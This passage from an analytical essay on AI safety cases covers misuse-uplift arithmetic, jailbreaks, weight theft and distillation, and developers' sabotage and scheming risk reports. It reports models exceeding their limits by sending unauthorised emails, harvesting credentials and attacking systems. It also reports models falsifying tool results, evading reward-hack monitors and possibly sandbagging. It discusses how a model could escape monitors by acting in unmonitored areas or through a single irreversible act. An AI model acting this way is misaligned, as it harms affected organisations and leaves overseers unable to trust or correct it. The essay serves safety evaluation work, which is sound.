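That leaves the chance of success with safeguards, *p*_post, which comes from shifting the curve for the unprotected assistant:

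*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who makes *r* requests needs *r*/*Q* days for the work itself and a further *E*(*r*) days for evasion. At the end, the attacker has the same chance of success as the work alone would have given. (The paper's printed formula for *R*_none contains *p*_pre, apparently a slip, since its definitions call for *p*_none.)

Clymer and colleagues keep the settings for their own example on an interactive website. The numbers here are invented, apart from the two-week minimum, and only show how the arithmetic works. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success would kill 1,000 people. Eight of the attackers would give up after 30 days and the other two after 90. Suppose also that red-teaming shows each day of useful work requires two more days of evasion, so everything takes three times as long. The 30-day attackers then get only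 ten days of useful work, which is below the two-week minimum, so their chance of success falls to zero. The 90-day attackers get 30 days.

| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected deaths per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 10 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 180 | 170 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 20 | 10 |

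The safeguards in this example remove most of the added harm. Half of the reduction comes from the impatient attackers, who give up too soon to succeed, and half from the patient ones, who get less useful work done.

The paper's own figures concern timing. After release, the red team continues to look for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer keeps updating its estimate. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method of getting the model to answer any request as if it had no safeguards. In the simulation, risk climbs gradually, because misuse attempts take time, and crosses the threshold after three months. The developer has promised to correct the problem within one month of identifying it, so it has two months to notice the jailbreak. A developer that took ten weeks to learn of a jailbreak circulating in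 private, and then needed the full month to correct it, would be about a week late.

The one-month response is an arbitrary example, and the three-month lag depends on the simulation's settings. A quick attacker could also begin on the day the jailbreak appeared and succeed two weeks later, before the developer's deadline. The top claim could still be true, because it limits expected harm and allows for some successful attacks. But the method suits only slow threats. A response within a month would be useless against an attacker who could do great damage with a few requests in an afternoon, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

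### The inputs that decide the answer

Red-teaming is the most expensive part of this exercise and produces only one of the seven inputs. The number of attempts matters just as much, and no laboratory test can measure it. Uplift is proportional to the number of attempts, so 100 attempts a year instead of ten would mean 100 added deaths instead of ten. If the threshold were 25 deaths, the developer could release the model if it estimated ten attempts but not if it estimated 30. Few people have ever tried to make a biological weapon, so experts could easily disagree by a factor of three.

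The model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that each is independent of the others. Releasing a capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried, and news of a working jailbreak might tempt more. A rise in attempts after a jailbreak would shorten the three-month lag in the simulation, which assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts.

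The effect of delay is just as uncertain. If all ten attackers in the invented example were willing to persist for 90 days, the assistant would add 50 deaths a year instead of ten, even though the red-team results would be the same. The developer has to ask experts how long would-be mass murderers stay motivated, and those experts probably have little evidence for a precise answer.

Some of the people who do try are not novices. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May 2026 while preparing a grant application. The proposed work would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic found signs that it was for a military research body. If so, a delay of some weeks probably wouldn't stop the people involved, because they would be paid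 to do the work. Clymer and colleagues' example case rests on a separate claim that the assistant can add risk only by helping novices. A developer that cannot support this claim needs another estimate for experts, which assumes different success rates and far more patience.

The formula can also overstate the benefit of very strong safeguards. Suppose each day of useful work required nine days of evasion. Even the 90-day attackers would then get only nine days of work, and their chance of success would fall to zero. That is lower than the 0.5% they had with no assistant, so under the formula the release would appear to save ten lives a year. This result depends on attackers continuing to use the assistant however little it helps, when real attackers would go back to their textbooks. In the calculation, a developer should therefore never let the chance of success with safeguards fall below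 the chance with no assistant.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise treating its results with caution. They recommend conservative estimates but warn that excessive caution would amount to "crying wolf". A single figure for uplift is not much use to someone judging a real case, so the developer should give a range and say which inputs would reverse the decision to release if they were wrong.

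One of the supporting claims is about the model rather than attackers. The red-team results are informative only if the model behaves after release as it did in the tests. To support this assumption, Clymer and colleagues argue that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself, that a misaligned model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices, and that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. These claims would normally belong in the accident argument. If better models make any of them false, the misuse argument also loses some of its support.

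### Anthropic's case on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has the longest-running published case of this kind. It began in May 2025, when the company applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes them as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make weapons. The protections were aimed only at certain tasks in weapons development, and biological weapons were the main concern.

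By February 2026, Anthropic had split the misuse argument in two. Its risk report that month relied on safeguards for known weapons and on the model's inability to help develop novel ones. The August ratings in the table come from Webull's reporting.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced groups, such as teams backed by experts |
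| Claim about the model | Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of biological and chemical knowledge | Opus 4.6 cannot yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons, or help novices enough |
| Main support | Classifiers, jailbreak repair, user vetting, security of the weights | Capability tests, with continued monitoring |
| Rating, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
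| Rating, August 2026 | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For known weapons, Anthropic starts by admitting that Opus 4.6 knows a great deal. Classifiers check the model's conversations in real time. Anthropic tests the classifiers by paying outsiders for successful attacks and through other red-teaming, and it fixes the weaknesses it finds. It manually vets any user who asks for an exemption. It gives particular attention to highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known, including their availability and its response to them. Controls on the model's weights are meant to stop anyone from taking the model outside these safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 is noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry and has lighter protections, so for that model Anthropic still relies on limited capability.

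Clymer and colleagues would ask for much of this evidence, but Anthropic expresses its conclusion in words rather than numbers. Readers cannot tell from "very low but not negligible" how many attackers the company expects, how long the classifiers would delay them, or how many deaths a year would change the rating. Searching public sources also cannot find a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret. Bounties can help if the discoverer would rather have the money than keep the secret.

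The rise in the rating for known weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to "low", has the same weakness, because outsiders cannot tell how much the risk increased.

For novel weapons, the misuse argument depends on the quality of the tests. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the equivalent finding for a later model relied on few experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. With so few, the result could change if one or two of them changed their minds. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. They want Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run larger trials with people, and commission independent assessments.

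Anthropic also updated its threshold for novel weapons, a policy change listed in its August report. Zvi says the change narrowed the threshold to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model can improve and still fall short of a narrower threshold, so the February and August ratings for novel weapons may not describe the same level of danger, even though they use the same words.

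Evidence from actual use suggests that the margin between what models can do and what would be dangerous is shrinking. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, so it applied lighter rules to such work. Newer models can handle much more complex science, and Anthropic has extended its restrictions to more biology questions that have both good and harmful uses. It blocked some projects without being able to tell whether they were for weapons or medicine.

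Only one misuse case in the September 2026 report, a large attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the newest Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly reassuring, but the people behind the biology cases tried to hide what they were doing, so other misuse of the newest models may have gone undetected.

### Access that goes around the safeguards

Every estimate so far assumes that attackers reach the model through the developer's safeguards. Clymer and colleagues make it a separate claim that these safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is on release. They support it partly with evidence that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Real developers can't take this for granted. Anthropic, for example, left its contractors' traffic unfiltered and concedes that its security would not stop the most capable states.

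Someone who steals the weights spends no time on evasion. In the formula, *E*(*r*) falls to zero and the chance of success returns to that of the unprotected model. Account bans and daily repairs no longer apply, and the developer can't restrict access within a month because it no longer controls access. In the invented example, a one in ten chance that a thief would publish the weights at the start of the year would raise the expected number of added deaths from ten to 26 (nine-tenths of ten, plus one-tenth of 170). Theft would account for 17 of those deaths, which further work on the classifiers could not prevent.

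Attackers can get part of the same result without stealing anything. In distillation, a common and often legitimate technique, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Distillation becomes "adversarial" when someone uses it to copy the teacher's abilities without permission. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's capability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. The copier can reproduce the teacher's core abilities and leave out its safety measures.

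Distillation can bypass the safeguards that the misuse argument relies on, and red-teaming may not detect this. The safeguard evaluation described above uses a set of harmful requests. But OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. None of those requests has to look dangerous, so classifiers for harmful content are unlikely to block them. The developer also cannot see what anyone later asks the student model, so monitoring after release would miss the resulting misuse.

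The attempts are large. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that during spikes on 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users who were trying to extract "protected reasoning", the model's intermediate steps, which the developer hides from users. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. It linked people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to the core of the campaign. Anthropic said that over ten days Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to it through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

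On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal test of stronger defences. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced in answer to an earlier prompt, adapting their methods as they went. OpenAI reports that they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* adds that the test used six different attacking models. When the attackers targeted the reasoning behind the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

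These are big improvements, but they come from OpenAI's own test, which compared two different models as well as two sets of safeguards. Even a low success rate can give a persistent copier a good deal of material. If the test rates applied to 16,000 attempts, which nobody has shown, successes would drop from 8,640 to 32. An attacker with thousands of accounts could respond by trying more often.

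More importantly, the figures measure the extraction of hidden reasoning, but a copier can also train on the answers that every customer sees. OpenAI trained one version of a student model on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on what users normally see, including summaries of that reasoning. After the first stage of training, according to OKDIARIO, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cyber tasks. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and fell behind with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. Its results give no reason to think that this protection prevents the transfer, so a safety case shouldn't treat 0.2% as the chance that someone copies the model.

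Defences at one company may also send copiers to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's estimate that new safeguards cut the data harvested from its models by about 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources said that Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. No public technical evidence confirms this, but it would be an ordinary response to being blocked. A developer that estimates the number of extraction attempts from its own past traffic could therefore be badly wrong.

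A writer can give theft and distillation each a claim and an estimate of its own, or openly exclude them from the top claim. Either way, the baseline needs care, because once an unprotected copy is in circulation, attackers have a better alternative to the original model. Their chance of success "without the assistant" goes up, so the measured uplift of the original goes down. A developer could lose control of its model and then report that continuing to offer it adds less risk than before. To prevent this, the case should count harm from any copy made from the model as part of the harm that the release contributes.

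## Building the accident argument

The misuse estimate starts from a number of attackers, but the accident argument has no comparable figure because nobody has a yearly rate at which models try to undermine their developers. The developer instead has to ask whether this particular model would try to do harm, so it needs evidence about what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

Evidence about tendencies is harder to trust. A red-teamer paid for each successful jailbreak is trying to succeed, so a failed attack is some evidence that the safeguards work. But a model with harmful goals would try to pass its alignment tests, so a pass is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) points out that a model inclined to sabotage has a clearer reason to hide this than a model skilled in virology has to hide its skill. An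 accident argument therefore also needs evidence that the model could not have fooled its testers.

The accident argument also has to cover honest mistakes. The model doesn't try to conceal these, so a developer can measure how often they occur, much as an engineer measures how often a valve sticks.

### The claim about sabotage

In October 2025, Anthropic published the first safety case about misalignment from a frontier developer, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. They found a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by the models deployed at the time would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

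According to a summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the safety case took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and resulted in a 60-page report on nine pathways to harm. Bowman said that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". An inability argument alone would therefore not have been enough, even for the models of 2025.

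Sabotage is narrower than misalignment. Anthropic (2025) uses the term for cases where a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. This excludes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and test-hardcoding (writing code that passes its tests without doing the job). In its February risk report, Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half.

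For Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined eight pathways to harm. The model could deliberately do safety research badly, either a little everywhere or in one well-chosen place. It could help later models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy its weights out of the company and run independently, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside the company. It could sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

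A developer can't copy this list unchanged into a release case. Most of the pathways involve the developer's own research and computers, and the danger begins when staff start using the model, which at Anthropic happens before the release. The list also leaves out the hospital that loses its records.

### Whether the model has dangerous goals

Anthropic's main concern is a "dangerous coherent misaligned goal", which a model would pursue consistently across many kinds of work while carefully concealing it. Anthropic makes three claims to argue that Opus 4.6 has no such goal, and says that none is sufficient by itself.

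The first concerns prior expectations. Anthropic claims that any model it trains by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have such a goal. Customers had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, widely and sometimes for important work, and Anthropic had seen no warning signs. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, so Anthropic expected it to have similar goals.

Anthropic also looked at what the training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so a task that rewarded gaining power could teach it to seek power. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 detailed information about each training environment and asked it to score the danger from 0 to 100. The grading failed to run for a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.5 was closely related to the model whose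 training it was judging.

Researchers at Anthropic have also deliberately tried to create misaligned models, which they call "model organisms". They found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce a model with a coherent or well-hidden bad goal. But most of those experiments used weaker models.

The argument from prior expectations gets weaker as the gain in capability from one model to the next gets larger. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave less weight to experience with earlier models because the gain was larger than those between previous releases.

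The second claim is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of a dangerous coherent goal. In the assessment, Anthropic used simulated scenarios, interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), monitoring of early use and tests by outsiders. Anthropic did find a lot of bad behaviour. Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, collected login credentials too aggressively and falsified the results of tools that had failed.

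Anthropic thinks a simple desire to complete the assigned task explains this pattern well enough without a hidden goal. That reading seems more natural, since the model made no apparent effort to hide its actions from a monitor that could see its reasoning. The assessment is less informative about "context-dependent" misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a few unusual situations. Nobody can test every situation, and Anthropic assumes that some rare cases may remain. It expects backdoors planted through poisoned data to be especially hard to catch.

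### Whether the model could have fooled the tests

Anthropic's third claim is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide a dangerous goal from such an assessment. Part of the evidence is that the model sometimes made careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong, ignoring tools it had, or deleting files by accident. Anthropic infers that a model this unreliable would probably have revealed the goal at some point in the many tests and monitored conversations.

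SHADE-Arena is a more direct measurement, in which testers tell the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on the main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, more often than other recent models. Anthropic says a model with a real hidden goal and similar ability would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught.

A model's chance of going unnoticed depends on how often it tries to misbehave. If that chance is 18% per attempt and the attempts are independent, a model would get through three attempts unnoticed about 0.6% of the time, but a model that needed to act only once would have the full 18% chance. The more relevant question here is whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. Anthropic ran a second test of this, but had little confidence in the results because it had brought out the model's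 ability so poorly.

Anthropic has also checked whether its methods can find bad models that it made itself.

| Models in the exercise | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model, trained to be subtly misaligned and hard to catch | Human investigators identified the problem and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models, instructed to behave oddly | An automated audit identified 7 of 10 |
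| Four Claude Sonnet 4 variants, with misalignment from realistic training | An automated audit rated all four as less aligned than the normal versions |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants, trained to sabotage Anthropic | A human and an automated auditor identified all three, and flagged neither of two harmless models |

These results are good, but the samples are small. An audit that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Only the Haiku exercise involved extensive work to make the bad trait hard to discover, and Anthropic did not train the three saboteurs to conceal anything. One of the automated audit's three misses was a model that quietly held back on research, which looks much like being bad at research. All these tests also become less informative if evaluation awareness lets a model behave better under test than elsewhere.

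### What a model could do without being caught

Anthropic adds a fourth claim in case the other three are wrong. It says that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without leaving a written trace and to carry out complicated long-term plans, and that the model would therefore find it very difficult to take ambitious harmful actions under the company's monitoring and security.

Anthropic looked for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning by replacing it with a paraphrase. The model did as well on mathematics problems as before, so it was not relying on a code in the exact wording. It gained a little from meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, in place of its reasoning, so some useful computation leaves no readable trace. Anthropic considers this much less dangerous than hidden messages because the model can't use it to work through a problem step by step.

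METR (2025) had raised a related objection to the pilot report, that Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. A model might slant an experiment without writing out a plan, as a biased researcher can. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still considered such reasoning unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

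METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and again agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible", but objected that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a version from 3 March, METR judged the evidence generally clear but again asked for more analysis in places.

METR also said it would have been less confident in its agreement if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not have this evidence yet. METR did not say how much its confidence would have dropped, so its review can't show that the same argument would have been strong enough before release.

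### When the model has the abilities that sabotage requires

By April 2026 the inability argument had become much weaker. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task in the risk pathways if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. The company could still argue that the model was bad at doing these tasks secretly and getting them right the first time.

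It also reorganised the argument around two questions, whether the model would attempt sabotage and whether the attempt would get past monitoring and security. In effect:

*chance of harm* = *chance of an attempt* × *chance that the attempt succeeds*

The second factor applies only when the model does try. A developer who estimates the two factors separately and multiplies them can underestimate the risk, because a model that is good at acting covertly could hide both its goals from testers and its actions from monitors. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it uses tests of covert ability to support both factors.

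Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is good at acting covertly.

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Model is bad at acting covertly (95% likely) | 1% | 5% |
| Model is good at acting covertly (5% likely) | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 1.95% | 7.75% |

Multiplying the two averages gives a risk of about 0.15%. Working out the risk in each row and then averaging gives about 0.65%, more than four times as much. Nearly all of that 0.65% comes from the unlikely case in which the model is good at acting covertly, so a writer of an accident argument should put the most work into testing the assumption that this case is unlikely.

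Anthropic's measurements were still fairly reassuring on this point. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. But the prompt contained the instructions for the secret task, and the model may have been more likely to mention those than a goal of its own. Anthropic also did not train the model specifically for the task, and could not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

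New evidence also covered training. Anthropic monitors training for "reward hacks", in which a model collects the reward without doing the task properly. It tested a key part of the monitor on known examples, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough for them to count as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could rewrite examples repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of them below that detection rate. Anthropic calls this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models to beat the monitor.

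In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error let the code that assigns rewards see the model's written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good rather than informative. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, yet the company's report on that model had counted the absence of direct pressure on its reasoning as a reason to trust it. METR and other readers of the February argument could not have taken the error into account.

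Anthropic also admitted that when it first let staff use Mythos Preview, it had not known how much risk the model posed. The most concerning behaviour in early use appeared during complicated internal work, and Anthropic's evaluation suite had not detected it. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra privileges, going beyond its assignment or destroying things to get around an obstacle. So a period of closely watched use matters more than the alignment assessment, at least for finding problems of this kind.

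The overall rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It excluded sabotage at other AI developers and in governments because only a small group of outside customers had access. A developer releasing such a model to everyone would have to include those pathways. Anthropic also said at first that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, but in a correction on 10 April it narrowed the claim to significant improvement on at least the failures it had already identified.

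### The argument of August 2026

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, it had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Date | Models | Rating | Evidence that carried most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Limited capabilities and experience with earlier models, in METR's judgement |
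| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Similarity to Opus 4.5, and an alignment assessment that the model probably couldn't fool |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Alignment evidence and monitoring, on the assumption that the model was bad at acting covertly |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low | The claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities |

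The August argument is more formal than the earlier ones. Anthropic separates misalignment it has already seen from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the latter into pervasive misalignment, which shows up across most situations, and context-dependent misalignment. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much catastrophic harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

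| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already seen | High | Low | Low |
| Missed, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Missed, context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with likelihood | Low |

Anthropic argues separately that its eight pathways cover enough of the risk and that nobody is likely to have planted dangerous misalignment. It supports the first claim mostly by saying that it thought carefully and found no other pathways.

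The estimate that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests on not having seen any, which is much weaker evidence if a model can act covertly. The argument about safeguards also depends on how well a model can act covertly. For reversible harm, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try several times, that many attempts would be visible to monitors, and that staff would notice at least one and stop the rest.

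Suppose monitoring covers 80% of the places where a model acts and catches half of the attempts there. A single attempt would escape detection 60% of the time, but ten attempts would all escape only about 0.6% of the time. This reasoning works for clumsy or persistent models, but it fails for a model that chooses to act in the unmonitored 20%, and it gives little protection against a single irreversible act. Anthropic addresses irreversible harm in a separate claim and concedes that sandbagging on research is inherently hard to detect.

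Real incidents have already tested part of this chain. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar says that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest real-world incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The models had made little effort to hide these attacks, so the delay is a serious problem for an argument that relies on staff noticing warning signs.

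Anthropic examined one case in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. The environment contained clear evidence that the model was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the evidence plainer, the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

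Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. This is evidence against the models having a secret plan, but a company whose systems a model breaks into suffers the damage either way. For a top claim about accidents, known, task-focused misalignment may matter more than the coherent hidden goals that most of Anthropic's argument is about.

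### Arguing that a model cannot scheme

A model is scheming when it covertly pursues misaligned goals. In 2024, Balesni and co-authors described how a developer might build a safety case against scheming. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of scheming, that it could scheme but couldn't do serious harm that way, or that control measures would stop it even if it tried. Evidence that the model is aligned could support any of these arguments.

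A scheming inability argument holds that a model lacks the abilities that successful scheming requires, so the developer needn't determine the model's goals, which is difficult. Google DeepMind researchers designed tests for this purpose in 2025. Five measure stealth, a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and its deployment, and to use this to reach a goal. The researchers argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the frontier models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

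A model that passes a test of the abilities needed for scheming might have no tendency to scheme, so passing doesn't show that it is dangerous, but the developer then needs another argument for safety. Failing is reassuring only if the developer has independent reason to think the model isn't sandbagging, such as its failure to improve after training on similar tasks.

The 2025 results can't support a case for a 2026 model. Mythos Preview still did badly on the covert tasks, so in April a limited form of the argument was reasonable for it. But Anthropic says that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1, which is evidence about the model's behavior but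 doesn't show that it was incapable of these things. For the newest models, inability to scheme can probably only be a supporting argument.

### Testing what the model actually does

A developer can also test a model's tendencies directly by giving it a task with a clear boundary and counting how often it crosses that boundary. OpenAI tests whether a model goes beyond the system it is authorised to attack. GPT-6 Astra reportedly did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards.

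If those figures are accurate, the difference is far too big to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size. Its cause is less clear. If Astra's safeguards were on during the test, they may account for some of the improvement, and the result would then apply only where the same safeguards run.

A developer that reports zero violations should also report how many cases it tested. With no violations in 100 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With none in 10,000, the limit falls to 0.03%, which would allow up to 300 violations in a million similar tasks. These limits apply only to tasks like those in the test. A model might respect the boundary when the instructions state it plainly but cross it when they are vague, as people's instructions often are.

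A test like this has a big advantage over the search for hidden goals because it measures the harmful behaviour itself, whatever caused it. An attack on the wrong company counts the same whether the model misread an address or did it to get a better score. The result applies only to the version that OpenAI tested, so a later version, such as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, needs its own test.

### Ordinary error

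Anthropic had dropped honest mistakes from its threat model by April. The threat model for Mythos Preview covered only actions that went against the company's principles for the model or were otherwise obviously undesirable.

A safety case that covers both scheming and error has to deal with some tension between the two arguments. When Opus 4.6 accidentally deletes files, Anthropic treats this as evidence that the model isn't reliable enough to keep a secret. For a hospital using the model, it is evidence that the model may delete patient records. A more reliable model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also weaken one of the reasons for thinking that the model can't deceive its testers. The developer therefore has to state whether a change in reliability has raised or lowered the overall risk, and count unreliability as evidence of accident risk as well as evidence against scheming.

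Errors are easier to estimate than sabotage because a developer can multiply a rate by a number of uses:

*unrecovered errors per year* = *N* × *e* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of risky actions per year, *e* is the share that go wrong, and *u* is the share of those mistakes that nobody catches or reverses in time. If customers ask a model to delete old files two million times a year and it picks the wrong folder once in 100,000 times, it will make 20 wrong deletions a year. If confirmation prompts and backups catch or reverse 95% of these, one customer a year permanently loses data.

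To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 error-free trials that resemble real use. It will often be easier to reduce *u* by making deletions reversible, limiting the model's permissions or having a person approve irreversible steps. But the developer can count these measures in the safety case only if customers use them. If a hospital turns off the confirmation prompts because they slow down its staff, its value of *u* will be higher than the one in the safety case.

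Few single mistakes would reach the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The greater danger is the same mistake happening in many places at once. If a thousand hospitals use the same model and a change in a common file format causes it to make errors, all thousand could lose records in the same week. The average error rate would not reveal this danger, because it doesn't measure whether errors happen together. A developer therefore needs to look for conditions that would make many copies of the model fail together, and to show that someone could stop them all quickly enough.

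## Choosing between two separate cases and one joint case

A developer with a misuse argument and an accident argument could publish them as two safety cases that never refer to each other, or place both under one top claim. Engineers who build medical devices and power plants have faced a similar choice, because they have to show both that a system won't hurt anyone by failing and that an attacker can't make it hurt anyone.

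### Three structures

With two independent cases, each team writes its own top claim and defends it.

```
Misuse is unlikely to          Accidents are unlikely to
cause severe harm              cause severe harm
        |                              |
 misuse argument                accident argument
        |                              |
 misuse evidence                accident evidence
```

Writing two separate cases takes the least coordination. Biologists and red-teamers can write one while alignment researchers write the other, and each team can revise its own independently. But neither team argues that the release as a whole is safe. The two cases may be hard to combine because they cover different versions of the model or define severe harm differently. Both teams could also overlook the risk of a planted backdoor.

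In a joint case with two branches, the developer makes one claim about the release and splits it by whether a human intended the harm.

```
      The release is unlikely to cause severe harm
              |                        |
          by misuse               by accident
              |                        |
       misuse evidence         accident evidence
```

In a joint case, the teams have to agree on one model, one period and one level of severity, and someone has to be responsible for the total risk. That takes longer, and one team's delay can hold up the other. The diagram also makes it look as if the branches meet only at the top. If the misuse branch relies on the model being well aligned, the diagram doesn't show this, and a reviewer could approve each branch without noticing the dependence.

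The remaining option is to add an explicit claim about how the branches affect each other.

```
      The release is unlikely to cause severe harm
          |               |                  |
      by misuse      by accident     interaction claim:
          |               |          the two results still
       misuse         accident       hold when considered
      evidence        evidence       together

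|
                                     shared assumptions,
                                     shared safeguards,
                                     combined threats
```

The interaction claim takes the most work to support, because somebody has to understand both branches well enough to compare them. If each branch contained ten claims, they would have 100 pairs to check, though most would take little time. The writer can still miss an interaction that nobody has thought of.

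### How engineers have combined safety and security

One way to build a joint case is to start with a finished safety case and ask what an attacker would change. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, do this for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient. One claim in their example is that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated. The wording can stay the same, but the claim matters much more once someone might tamper with the pump on its way to the hospital. Other claims are new, such as the claim that the device doesn't leak information that would make a successful attack more likely.

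Bloomfield and colleagues break the statement "system is safe and secure" into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. Writing out the claims and their support helps engineers decide where each issue belongs. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that someone could attack the evidence itself, for example through a software tool that deliberately fails to report what it finds. For an AI developer, that tool might be a model that grades the answers red-teamers obtain. A misaligned grader could hide failures, so the misuse evidence would depend on the claim that the grader is not misaligned.

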